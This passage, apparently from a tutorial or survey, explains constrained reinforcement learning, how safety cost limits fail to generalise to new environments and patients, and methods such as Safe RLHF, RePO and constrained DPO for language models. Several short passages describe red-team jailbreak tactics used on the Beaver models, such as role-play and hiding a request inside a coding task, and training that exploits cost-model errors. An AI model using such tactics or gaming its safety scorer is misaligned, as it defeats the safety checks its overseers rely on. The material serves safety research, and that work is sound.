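A constraint would still have depended on the training levels, because its cost is measured only there. Suppose PPO-Lagrangian trains on ten fixed levels until the agent never touches lava in any of them. The measured cost is then zero and λ decreases towards zero, even if the same policy would often fall into lava in other levels. Training on more levels helps. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier experiments on similar grids in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 environments, the same as the number of layouts in the Safety Gym run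 above.

### Obstacles in unfamiliar places

A new test level can still closely resemble the training levels. For example, if the training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard, an agent can reach a goal on a white square by interpolating between routes it has learned. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* to explain why they changed the distribution of goals and obstacles between training and testing. They trained policies on maps with both mostly near the centre, and tested them on maps with both mostly near the edge.

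Moeini and colleagues' simplest environment is a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. Stepping on an obstacle adds 1 to the cost. The probability of an obstacle at distance x from the centre is proportional to exp(−0.5x) in training and to exp(0.5x) in the test. A square next to the centre is therefore about ten times as likely as a corner square to hold an obstacle in training, and about a tenth as likely in the test. They prove that the overlap between the two distributions shrinks to zero as the factor, here 0.5, grows towards infinity. At 0.5, the formula still gives an overlap of about half for a single obstacle, so the test maps would be unusual in training but not impossible.

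The agent perceives its own position but not the goal or the obstacles. It has to step on obstacles to learn where they are, so the only way it could guarantee zero cost is to stay where it started.

The tested method, SCARED, is related to PPO-Lagrangian, but its policy network receives two additional inputs, the whole history of earlier episodes on the same map and the amount of cost the limit still allows in the current episode. The weights stay fixed during the test, but the agent's behaviour can change as the history grows, which is called in-context reinforcement learning.

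SCARED also changes the penalty. If J_k is the expected cost of the k-th episode on a map, training maximises

expected total reward − λ × sum over k of max(0, J_k − d),

and λ rises or falls with the excess of the worst episode. Suppose the limit is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 12, 4 and 2. An ordinary multiplier on their total would count an excess of 7 − 1 − 3 = 3, because the two cheap episodes offset the expensive one. SCARED counts 7. Moeini and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal within the limit if this update leaves both the policy and λ unchanged, assuming that the duality gap is zero. They do not prove that training reaches such a point. In practice, the costs in the update come from training maps, so the case for safety on the edge-heavy maps rests on the experiments.

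In those experiments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes on new maps, and nearly all episodes stayed within the chosen limit. The comparison did not include plain PPO-Lagrangian. The closest baseline, Safe AD, is a network trained to imitate the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian runs. It did fairly well on the grid but adapted more slowly than SCARED. With simulated robots on edge-heavy maps, Safe AD's reward rose but its cost did not fall. In a running task with the ant, where only the target speed was new, its cost rose and its reward fell.

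Two other baselines update their weights on each new task. One of them, SafeMeta, earned high rewards in the running tasks but did not reduce its violations.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) repeats these tests and reports the costs as numbers. It compares SCARED with and without a shield, an extra check on each action while the policy is in use. A critic estimates the future cost of each candidate action. If the estimate exceeds the remaining allowance by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(−x), which is 0.37 for an excess of 1. Each row of the table averages results over cost limits spread across the range shown.

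| Environment | What is new | Cost limits | SCARED's cost | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Obstacles and goals near the edge | 1–15 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Point | Obstacles and goals near the edge | 10–50 | 4.00 | 2.99 |
| Car | Obstacles and goals near the edge | 10–50 | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| HalfCheetah | Target speed | 0–5 | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Ant | Target speed | 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.34 |

SCARED's average costs were far below most of the limits in the first three rows. One likely reason is that its multiplier responds to the worst episode, which leaves a margin in the others. SCARED also used little of the permitted cost to earn reward. On the grid, the shield raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 while roughly halving the cost.

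The figures for Point and Car overstate the shield's benefit because they leave out the first episodes, in which the shielded robot had the higher cost. In a separate comparison across cost limits, which averaged over all episodes, the shield lowered cost by only 2% for Point and 1% for Car. Its remaining violations occurred at limits close to zero, where a small error in the critic is enough to cause one. SafeMeta did much worse in the HalfCheetah task, where its average cost was about 6 and the limit was 1.

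### New combinations of cost limits

A designer may also change the cost limit after training. PPO-Lagrangian's policy does not take the limit as an input, so a policy trained with a limit of 25 will still have a cost of about 25 after the designer lowers the limit to 10. The designer has to train the policy again to meet the new limit.

In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) studied a constrained method that takes several limits as inputs. The method is not Lagrangian, and it learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Its hardest tasks have three limits: one on collisions or leaving the permitted area, one on moving too fast, and one on moving too slowly. These can conflict, since a drone that slows down to avoid a collision may break the limit on moving too slowly.

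In CORMA, a separate network for each constraint predicts how much reward is feasible with the remaining allowance. Each prediction is a bell curve. CORMA multiplies the curves together, using weights from another network, and then chooses actions that aim for a reward drawn from the result. Suppose the collision network predicts a reward of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, the speed network predicts 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and both have equal weight. The combined curve peaks at 68. The more certain prediction counts for more, but the most likely target is still higher than the collision network's estimate, so combining the curves does not guarantee that every limit holds.

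Ni and colleagues measure how unfamiliar a set of limits is by its relative distance from the nearest set in the recorded data. For three limits with relative changes u, v and w, the distance is √((u² + v² + w²)/3). Halving all three limits gives 0.5, and halving one gives 0.29. In a task where a drone flies in a circle, CORMA kept all three costs within their limits at slight, moderate and severe distances. The baselines' violations grew with the distance.

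This test covered one task, and neither the drone nor its surroundings changed. It is also weak evidence about Lagrangian methods, because the three offline Lagrangian baselines did badly even in the main comparison, which did not test unseen limits. They broke at least one limit on eight, nine and ten of the ten tasks in that comparison. On the drone task, their worst costs were between 1.57 and 2.76 times the limit.

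### The same policy with new patients

The tests described so far kept the physics the same. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the transition probabilities by moving policies from one simulated diabetes patient to others. Their study includes PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS, so it is the most direct evidence on the algorithms described in earlier sections.

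The policy recommends insulin doses and meals based on glucose readings, the amount of insulin still active in the body and a record of meals. It does not receive the physiological parameters that differ between patients, such as how strongly insulin acts and how quickly the body absorbs it.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 40. A dose of 2.5 units brings it to 120, in the middle of the healthy range. In a second patient who also starts at 220, one unit lowers glucose by 60, so the same dose brings it to 70, the threshold for dangerously low glucose. If the two patients have the same readings and history, the policy recommends the same dose to both.

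The researchers tested eight constrained algorithms. For each algorithm, they trained a separate policy on one patient for every combination of three age groups and three forms of diabetes and its treatment. They then tested the policies, without further training, on nine other patients for each type of diabetes.

Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays in the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. The risk index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, about 8 at both 70 and 180, and about 22 at both 50 and 250, so it rises much faster when glucose is too low than when it is too high. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety requirements in training.

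| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
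| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

The first three algorithms are Lagrangian. RCPO is Tessler and colleagues' method. CUP, like PCPO, projects its updates back towards the constraint. CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that lower cost.

Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient but failed both on the new patients. Under PPO-Lagrangian, glucose was outside the healthy range for about 3.5 hours a day in the training patient and 6 hours a day in the new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, did not get worse, but it had never learned to control glucose.

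Of the seven algorithms, those that did better on the training patient generally lost more on the new ones. FOCOPS and CUP had the most time in range in training and the largest drops, about 12 percentage points each, while TRPO-Lagrangian had the least time in range and dropped by 8 points. The gap between the best and worst algorithms shrank from nearly 7 points in training to less than 4 on the new patients. Part of the difference in training therefore came from how well each algorithm fitted one patient.

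These figures measure clinical outcomes, not cost against the limit d. In training, the cost combined each action's predicted effect on glucose risk with penalties for intervening too often. Kwon and colleagues report that accumulated cost and the risk index rise together, so the policies' costs probably also rose with the new patients. The table does not show by how much, or whether they exceeded d.

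Other features of the study make the size of the gap uncertain. Test episodes lasted seven days, compared with one day in training, so errors had longer to accumulate. Some of the new patients may be harder to treat under any policy, which the researchers could have checked by also training policies on those patients. All eight algorithms were constrained, so the results do not show whether constrained training made the policies safer on new patients than ordinary training would have. Training on a single patient resembles training on Kenton and colleagues' smallest sets of levels, and training on many patients might narrow the gap.

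The policies failed even though a patient's recent history contained useful information. Kwon and colleagues added a shield with a glucose model that adjusts to each patient using a sample of their data. The shield raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 8 percentage points for patients with type 1 diabetes, 14 for those with type 2 who used an insulin pump, and 4 for those with type 2 who did not, although glucose also became more variable in this last group.

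### Why the limit does not carry over

Constrained training tends to remove any margin that could absorb a change. At the solution of the constrained problem,

λ*(J_C − d) = 0.

Either λ* is zero, meaning the limit does not reduce the reward, or the expected cost equals the limit d. Both main algorithms push the expected cost towards d, because they use any room below the limit to gain more reward. If a policy's cost is 25 and the limit is 25, the policy breaks the limit in any environment that raises its cost. A policy with a cost of 15 would stay within the same limit even if its cost rose by two-thirds.

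Cost can increase a lot even if the environment changes only slightly. Suppose the robot spends 100 steps of each episode within 5 cm of a hazard zone without entering it, because the shortest route runs along the edge. These steps add nothing to its cost in training. On a wetter floor, where the robot slides 5 cm further towards the zones, they could add as much as 100. A distance sensor that reads 5 cm too long could have the same effect on a dry floor, because the policy would act as if the robot were 5 cm further from the zones than it is.

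λ is not part of the finished policy, so it cannot adjust to the higher cost. Saving its final value for retraining would not help much either, because the right value depends on the environment. At the fork in the robot's path, λ = 0.2 was right for a limit of 10. Suppose a better floor lowers the cost of the short route from 20 to 16. The original policy, which takes each route half the time, now has an expected cost of 8 and stays within the limit. Retraining with λ fixed at 0.2 would score the short route at 10 − 0.2 × 16 = 6.8 and the long one at 6. The retrained policy would therefore always take the short route, at a cost of 16, and break the limit even though the floor is safer. The right multiplier for the new floor is 0.25.

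λ could keep adapting if training continued in the new environment, but it would need violations to learn from. Suppose the cost rises to 60 at a limit of 25, and λ has to increase from 3 to 6. With the learning rate of 0.035 used earlier, each batch adds 1.225, so this takes three batches. At 20 episodes each, the robot would spend about 3,600 steps in unsafe states, although the limit allows 1,500 over the same number of episodes. With one-day episodes, a diabetes patient would need 60 days of unsafe treatment before the penalty was right, and the policy would still have to adjust to it. Kwon and colleagues point out that ethical constraints rule out retraining patients' controllers by trial and error. SafeMeta's results also show that updating the weights in a new environment does not by itself bring the cost within the limit.

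A network's output is also least reliable in states that were rare in training. Suppose hazard zones surround the goal in one layout out of 10,000. A training run of 10,000 episodes (10 million steps) then contains about one episode with this layout, and the policy's behaviour there depends mostly on what it learned in other layouts. A mistake would be hard to see in the average training cost, because even an episode with the maximum cost of 1,000 would raise the average by only 0.1. In a building where half the rooms have this layout, the same mistake would add 500 to the average cost.

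The cost critic has the same weakness. It learns from states the robot visits, and the robot visits fewer dangerous states as it learns to avoid danger. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO do not use the critic after training, but its errors have already influenced the policy. A shield that uses a critic to check every action still depends on it directly. A cautious critic's estimate for an action should be at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the estimated cost of everything after it. Kwon and colleagues tested this in their shield for SCARED and found that the critic met the condition about 90% of the time in three environments, but about 70% of the time on the grid and in HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah also had the largest errors in predicting the next state, and the researchers suggest that these errors made the shield too cautious there. The average reward fell from 253 to 154, and the cost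 also fell.

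## How the cost constraint is applied to language models

Developers can also limit expected cost when they train a language model, making its responses as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmfulness at or below a set level. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian with a few changes. In the robot tasks, a simulator measured the cost, but no simulator can measure how harmful text is. Safe RLHF therefore trains another neural network, the cost model, on human judgements to estimate harm.

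### A response as an episode

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, each new token is an action, and the policy π gives the probability of each possible next token. The episode ends when the model outputs an end marker or reaches the maximum length. Reward and cost are zero until the last token. For a prompt x and complete response y, the reward model then gives a score R(x, y) for how helpful the response is, and the cost model gives a score C(x, y) for how harmful it is.

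The transition probabilities are trivial here because the next state is always the old text with the chosen token added, so there is no equivalent of the robot's wet floor. The expected cost still depends on the distribution of prompts and on the cost model. Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations. In a longer conversation, the user's replies would be part of the transitions, and the developer would not know their probabilities.

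Dai and colleagues initially aim for C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they use a less strict constraint on expected cost, which requires the average of C(x, y) over prompts and responses to be at most d, which they set to zero or below.

### The reward model and the cost model

Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. An annotator who gives a single ranking must decide which matters more when the two conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. The annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness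 and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The reward model is a copy of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, whose last layer the researchers replaced with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of responses, training minimises

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z),

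where y₁ is the response that annotators found more helpful. This loss assumes that people prefer y₁ with probability σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), so a difference of 2 corresponds to 88%. Only differences count. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged.

A cost limit needs a fixed zero, which rankings alone cannot supply. The cost model's loss therefore has two extra terms:

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂)).

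Here y₁ is the more harmful response, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Suppose both responses are unsafe and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1. The pairwise term is 0.13 and the two sign terms add up to 0.36. Lowering both costs by 2 leaves the pairwise term unchanged but raises the sum of the sign terms to 1.63, because one unsafe response now has a negative cost. The sign terms also allow a cost to be read as a probability. A cost of +2 corresponds to an 88% probability that annotators would call the response unsafe, and a cost of −3 corresponds to a 5% probability.

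Both the comparison term and the sign terms in the loss matter. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier, which is not trained on comparisons, as the cost, training reduced harm much less. Without the sign terms, the cost would have no fixed zero point to compare with the limit, so λ could not adjust. A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project picked the more harmful of two test responses 70% of the time and got the sign right for 86% of responses.

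### One update of Safe RLHF

In each update, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score them. The algorithm then adds a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, a frozen copy from the start of the round. The penalty for each token is proportional to log(π/π_ref), the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The algorithm subtracts half the penalty from the reward and adds the other half to the cost. With the usual weights, the complete score of a response is

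(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × (sum of log(π/π_ref) over its tokens).

Splitting the penalty this way keeps its strength at β/2 for any value of λ. With β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.035 for making one token twice as likely as in the reference model.

The multiplier follows a different rule from the one described earlier for PPO-Lagrangian:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where α is a learning rate and J_C is a moving average of the costs that the cost model has recently given. Because the rule changes the logarithm, λ always stays positive. λ also changes faster when it is large. Suppose α = 0.04, the limit is −3 and the average cost is −1. A multiplier of 1 rises to 1.08, while a multiplier of 3 rises to 3.81. A very small multiplier recovers slowly. At the same excess, λ needs more than 100 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, compared with 12 under the ordinary rule, and the moving average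 adds a further delay.

PPO then updates the policy, with separate clipped objectives for reward and cost and a clipping range of 0.1. In both objectives, the published formula uses PPO's minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. The minimum suits reward, which training should raise, but is wrong for cost, which training should lower. If an update has already made a costly token more than 10% more likely, the cost term stops pushing its probability down, whereas a maximum would continue to do so. The total loss also includes a supervised loss on the instruction data used to train the model before RLHF.

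### Three training rounds in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples of instructions and responses. They chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers, often to the same prompt. They then ran the procedure three times, collecting new responses and judgements and training new reward and cost models in each round.

| Round | Resulting model | Cost limit | Initial λ | α | Cost model's accuracy on safe/unsafe |
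|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaver-v1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | Beaver-v2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | Beaver-v3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

By the end of the first round, the model responded safely to most of the original safety prompts. Before each later round, team members therefore attacked the latest model, a practice known as red-teaming, and added successful prompts to the set. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the request in a task. Beaver-v1 would not judge officials by race when asked directly, but it wrote a Python program that did so. It also sometimes refused a question and then answered it while explaining the refusal. In the paper's examples, Beaver-v3 refused all of these requests.

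The paper's best-known result is that the share of responses humans labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. A cost model that misjudges one response in seven could not have measured a share as low as 2.45%. Human evaluators also compared the two models' responses, and Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. On the standard version of that scale, leads of this size mean winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 and 268 points.

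The researchers built the evaluation set from prompts written for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The 2.45% figure therefore applies to prompts that resemble those used in training. It also reflects the whole procedure, including the new prompts and fresh judgements in each round, not just the constraint.

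Dai and colleagues isolated the effect of the constraint in the first round, where they also trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, very low and very high penalties improved results on one aim at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive multiplier. Conventional RLHF, which uses a single overall preference, improved helpfulness but reduced harm much less.

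Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide a partial outside check in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, which evaluates Alpaca-7B and the released Beaver-v1. The first-round cost model rated 56% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 9% of Beaver-v1's as harmful. GPT-4o rated 76% and 49% as unsafe, respectively, using prompts mostly from other datasets. Beaver-v1 did better in both evaluations, but the estimates of how much harm remained differed widely. Neither evaluation tests the 2.45% figure, which is for a later model.

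### Safety compensation

Suppose a model answers three prompts with costs of −6, −5 and +8. The average is −1, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though the third response is harmful. Very safe responses make up for unsafe ones, which Peng and colleagues call safety compensation.

In the robot tasks, costs could not be negative, so a limit on the average cost also restricted how often severe episodes could occur. Negative costs remove that restriction. If refusals have a cost of −12 and harmful answers a cost of +8, a model can answer 60% of prompts harmfully, refuse the rest, and still have an average cost of 0.

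The compensation also affects training. In the example, the average cost is below the limit, so Safe RLHF lowers λ and puts more weight on helpfulness. Lowering the cost of the safest response from −6 to −9 reduces the average by 1, which counts as much toward the constraint as lowering the cost of the harmful response from 8 to 5.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, counts only positive costs. It maximises

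J_R(π) − λ × average of max(0, C(x, y)),

again with a KL penalty. For the three responses the average of the positive part is (0 + 0 + 8)/3 = 2.67. Making the safest response even safer no longer changes this number, while lowering the harmful one from 8 to 5 reduces it to 1.67. The average is zero only if no response has a positive cost, which was the original aim of Safe RLHF.

RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It trains on the safe ones for reward alone and on the unsafe ones for a weighted combination of reward and cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian. After each batch, λ rises by its learning rate times the average positive cost, up to a maximum set by the designer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the batch above would raise λ by 0.27.

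λ can never fall, as with the robots whose cost limit was zero. Slater's condition fails for the same reason: no policy can bring the average of a non-negative number below zero, so there is no room to spare. A language model also gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, unless the software that samples from it excludes unlikely tokens. Training can therefore make harmful responses rare but cannot literally satisfy the constraint. The cap on λ accepts this, since the penalty on a harmful response stays finite.

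To show the effect of compensation, Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, compared with only a few with RePO. The main experiments used Alpaca-7B and the smaller, newer Llama 3.2-3B. SACPO, another constrained method, trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

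| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
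| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF brought the average cost almost 7 below the limit, but 23% of responses still had a positive cost. RePO reduced that share to 9% and slightly increased the reward. These figures come from the same cost model that guided the training, but GPT-4o also rated RePO's models the safest.

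The comparison between RePO and Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the positive part, because other settings also differed, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it did. On Alpaca-7B, they represented Safe RLHF with the released Beaver-v1, which another team had trained. On Llama 3.2-3B, they trained both methods but gave RePO's policy a learning rate two and a half times as high. The experiment with selected prompts is better evidence that compensation occurs, because the average cost in that experiment met the limit from the start.

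### Training on preferences without reinforcement learning

PPO is expensive for language models and can be unstable. Other methods avoid it by using a formula for the best policy. For a fixed λ, and with a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( (R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. Response A has a reward of 4 and a cost of +3, and response B a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. With β = 1, the best policy changes with λ as follows.

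| λ | Probability of A | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.48 | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 5% | −1.8 |

The KL penalty discourages the policy from abandoning either response, so the policy changes smoothly with λ, unlike the robot's choice at the fork. A single fixed λ can therefore meet the limit exactly. The table also shows safety compensation in the ideal solution, since the best policy at a limit of 0 still gives the harmful response 40% of the time.

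Rearranging the formula for λ = 0 shows that β log(π/π_ref) equals the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this quantity for R in the reward model's loss and trains the policy directly on pairs of ranked responses, so it needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO is difficult to apply for other values of λ because annotators ranked responses by helpfulness and by harm, not by R − λC.

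Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the cost constraint by relabelling the preference data. Existing models score each response for reward R and cost C, and the algorithm draws a new label that prefers A to B with probability σ(Δ), where Δ is A's R − λC minus B's. In the example, A wins 88% of the time at λ = 0, half the time at λ = 0.4 and 5% of the time at λ = 1. DPO trains on the new pairs, the cost model measures the new policy's average cost, and the algorithm raises or lowers λ before the next round. The method replaces PPO with simpler supervised training, but each new λ requires new labels and another DPO run. It relies on the cost model both to relabel the data and to check whether the policy meets the cost limit.

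Liu and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 prompts with five responses each, at a cost limit of 0.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost (±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

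The constrained DPO paper calls the policy with λ = 0.4 optimal because it has the highest reward of those within the cost limit. If this policy's costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 16.7, about 49% of its responses have a positive cost. At λ = 1, the share would be about 22%. The paper's claim of a strong safety guarantee therefore applies only to the average measured cost. The gain in reward over Beaver-v1 is hard to interpret because the constrained DPO models started from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 from the older LLaMA.

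Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models to train. Safe RLHF trains three: a reward model, a cost model and the final policy. Their method trains two, a policy π_R that DPO fits to the helpfulness rankings and the final policy π. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other gives

C(x, y) = (β/λ) × log( π_R(y|x)/π(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

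The cost of a response determines how much less likely the final policy should make it. In the example, A's cost is 5 higher than B's. With λ = 0.4 and β = 1, the odds of A against B should fall by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, from 7.4:1 under π_R to 1:1 under the final policy. The method puts this expression for cost into the pairwise loss and trains π on people's rankings of harm, without a separate cost model.

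Rankings still do not determine where zero lies on the cost scale, so the method needs another way to decide whether the policy meets the limit. In the theoretical version, people label each of the policy's responses as safe or unsafe several times, and the share of unsafe labels estimates the cost. Du and colleagues considered this too expensive in practice. They either fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4, so that it no longer adjusted to the limit, or updated it using the cost model from Safe RLHF.

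A proof shows that the expected violation of the cost limit shrinks towards zero with more iterations, more labels and preference data that cover the possible responses well. The proof applies to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training, so individual policies may exceed the limit. Its error terms also grow with the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible responses of just 20 tokens, so the bound is not useful for an actual language model.

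In tests scored by the first-round Beaver models, the method beat every alternative on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. On the Safe RLHF test set, Beaver-v3 still did better than the method. With λ fixed, the method could be trained on a single processor with 96 GB of memory, which was not enough for Safe RLHF. The version with an adaptive λ ran on four such processors and, with less than an hour of additional training, did clearly better than the version with λ fixed at 2.

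### Applying the penalty when the model responds

A developer can also leave the language model's weights unchanged and apply the penalty while the model is in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called LARA. In its simplest form, LARA uses best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N responses to each prompt and the software returns the one with the highest R − λC.

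To find λ, LARA samples several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set and scores them with the reward and cost models. It then reweights these samples according to the formula for π* to estimate the expected cost of the best policy at any λ, without training that policy. The expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search finds the λ at which it equals the limit. For the two responses in the earlier example, the search would return 0.48. Safe RLHF uses λ only during training, but LARA keeps it as part of the system, so the developer can meet a new limit by repeating the search.

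Chittepu and colleagues argue that λ has an exact interpretation for methods that choose among complete responses, but best-of-N does not follow the formula exactly. At λ = 0.48, response B scores 2.96 and A scores 2.56, so with N = 8 the software returns B unless all eight samples are A. The expected cost is then −1.98 instead of 0. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen 2.5-3B, the calibrated λ was still close to the boundary, with smaller multipliers breaking the limit and larger ones reducing helpfulness unnecessarily. For methods that adjust the probability of each token as the model writes, they describe the calibrated λ as a heuristic. They also warn that the search may give the wrong λ if the calibration prompts differ from those in use.

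On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better than all of them. LARA avoids retraining but requires generating and scoring N responses for every prompt.

LARA uses a cost model both to choose λ and to select each response. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on BeaverTails, a dataset with the same 14 categories of harm, and evaluated the responses with Safe RLHF's cost model. Raising λ made the best-of-N responses safer according to that model's scores, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues note that GPT's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the Beaver models), so they may not have reflected a trade-off between the two. Alternatively, a higher λ may have selected responses that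 were safer only by the cost models' scores. Human ratings could have distinguished these explanations, but the evaluation used only models as judges.

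## Whether the constraint holds on new prompts

Safe RLHF limits a language model's average cost over the prompts used in training. Users' prompts may resemble those, raise new topics, take a new form, or be deliberate attempts to make the model fail. The rate of harmful responses depends heavily on the kind of prompt. Dai and colleagues found harmful responses to 2.45% of their own evaluation prompts. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) tested another model trained with Safe RLHF and found harmful responses to 43% of adversarial prompts.

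### Two ways to fail

After training, the language model writes its responses without using the cost model. Its weights reflect which responses had a low cost in training, but it may still write a harmful response to an unfamiliar prompt. The cost model can also fail, by giving a low cost to a kind of harmful response that annotators never judged. Suppose a language model gives 30 harmful responses to 100 prompts on a new topic. If the cost model gives a high cost to all 30, the average cost rises and the developer notices, but if it gives a high cost to only 5, the measured average can stay below the limit.

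Errors in the cost model also matter during training, because training favours any response with a low measured cost, including harmful ones whose cost the model underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in reward models, where it is called over-optimisation. The score keeps rising while the quality people care about improves and then gets worse. With a cost model, the measured cost would keep falling while actual harm fell and then rose. The KL penalty in Safe RLHF limits this by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

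The evaluation by Peng and colleagues, described in the previous section, fits this pattern. GPT-4o rated more responses unsafe than Safe RLHF's first-round cost model did, and the gap grew from 20 percentage points for Alpaca-7B to 40 for Beaver-v1, which was trained with Safe RLHF against that cost model. The gap should widen if training exploits errors in the cost model, but a judge that applies a stricter standard could also produce some of the gap.

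### Prompts like those in training

Held-out prompts from the same source as the training data are the easiest test. Safe RLHF did best on such prompts in the comparison with LARA by Chittepu and colleagues, according to both the Beaver models' scores and GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

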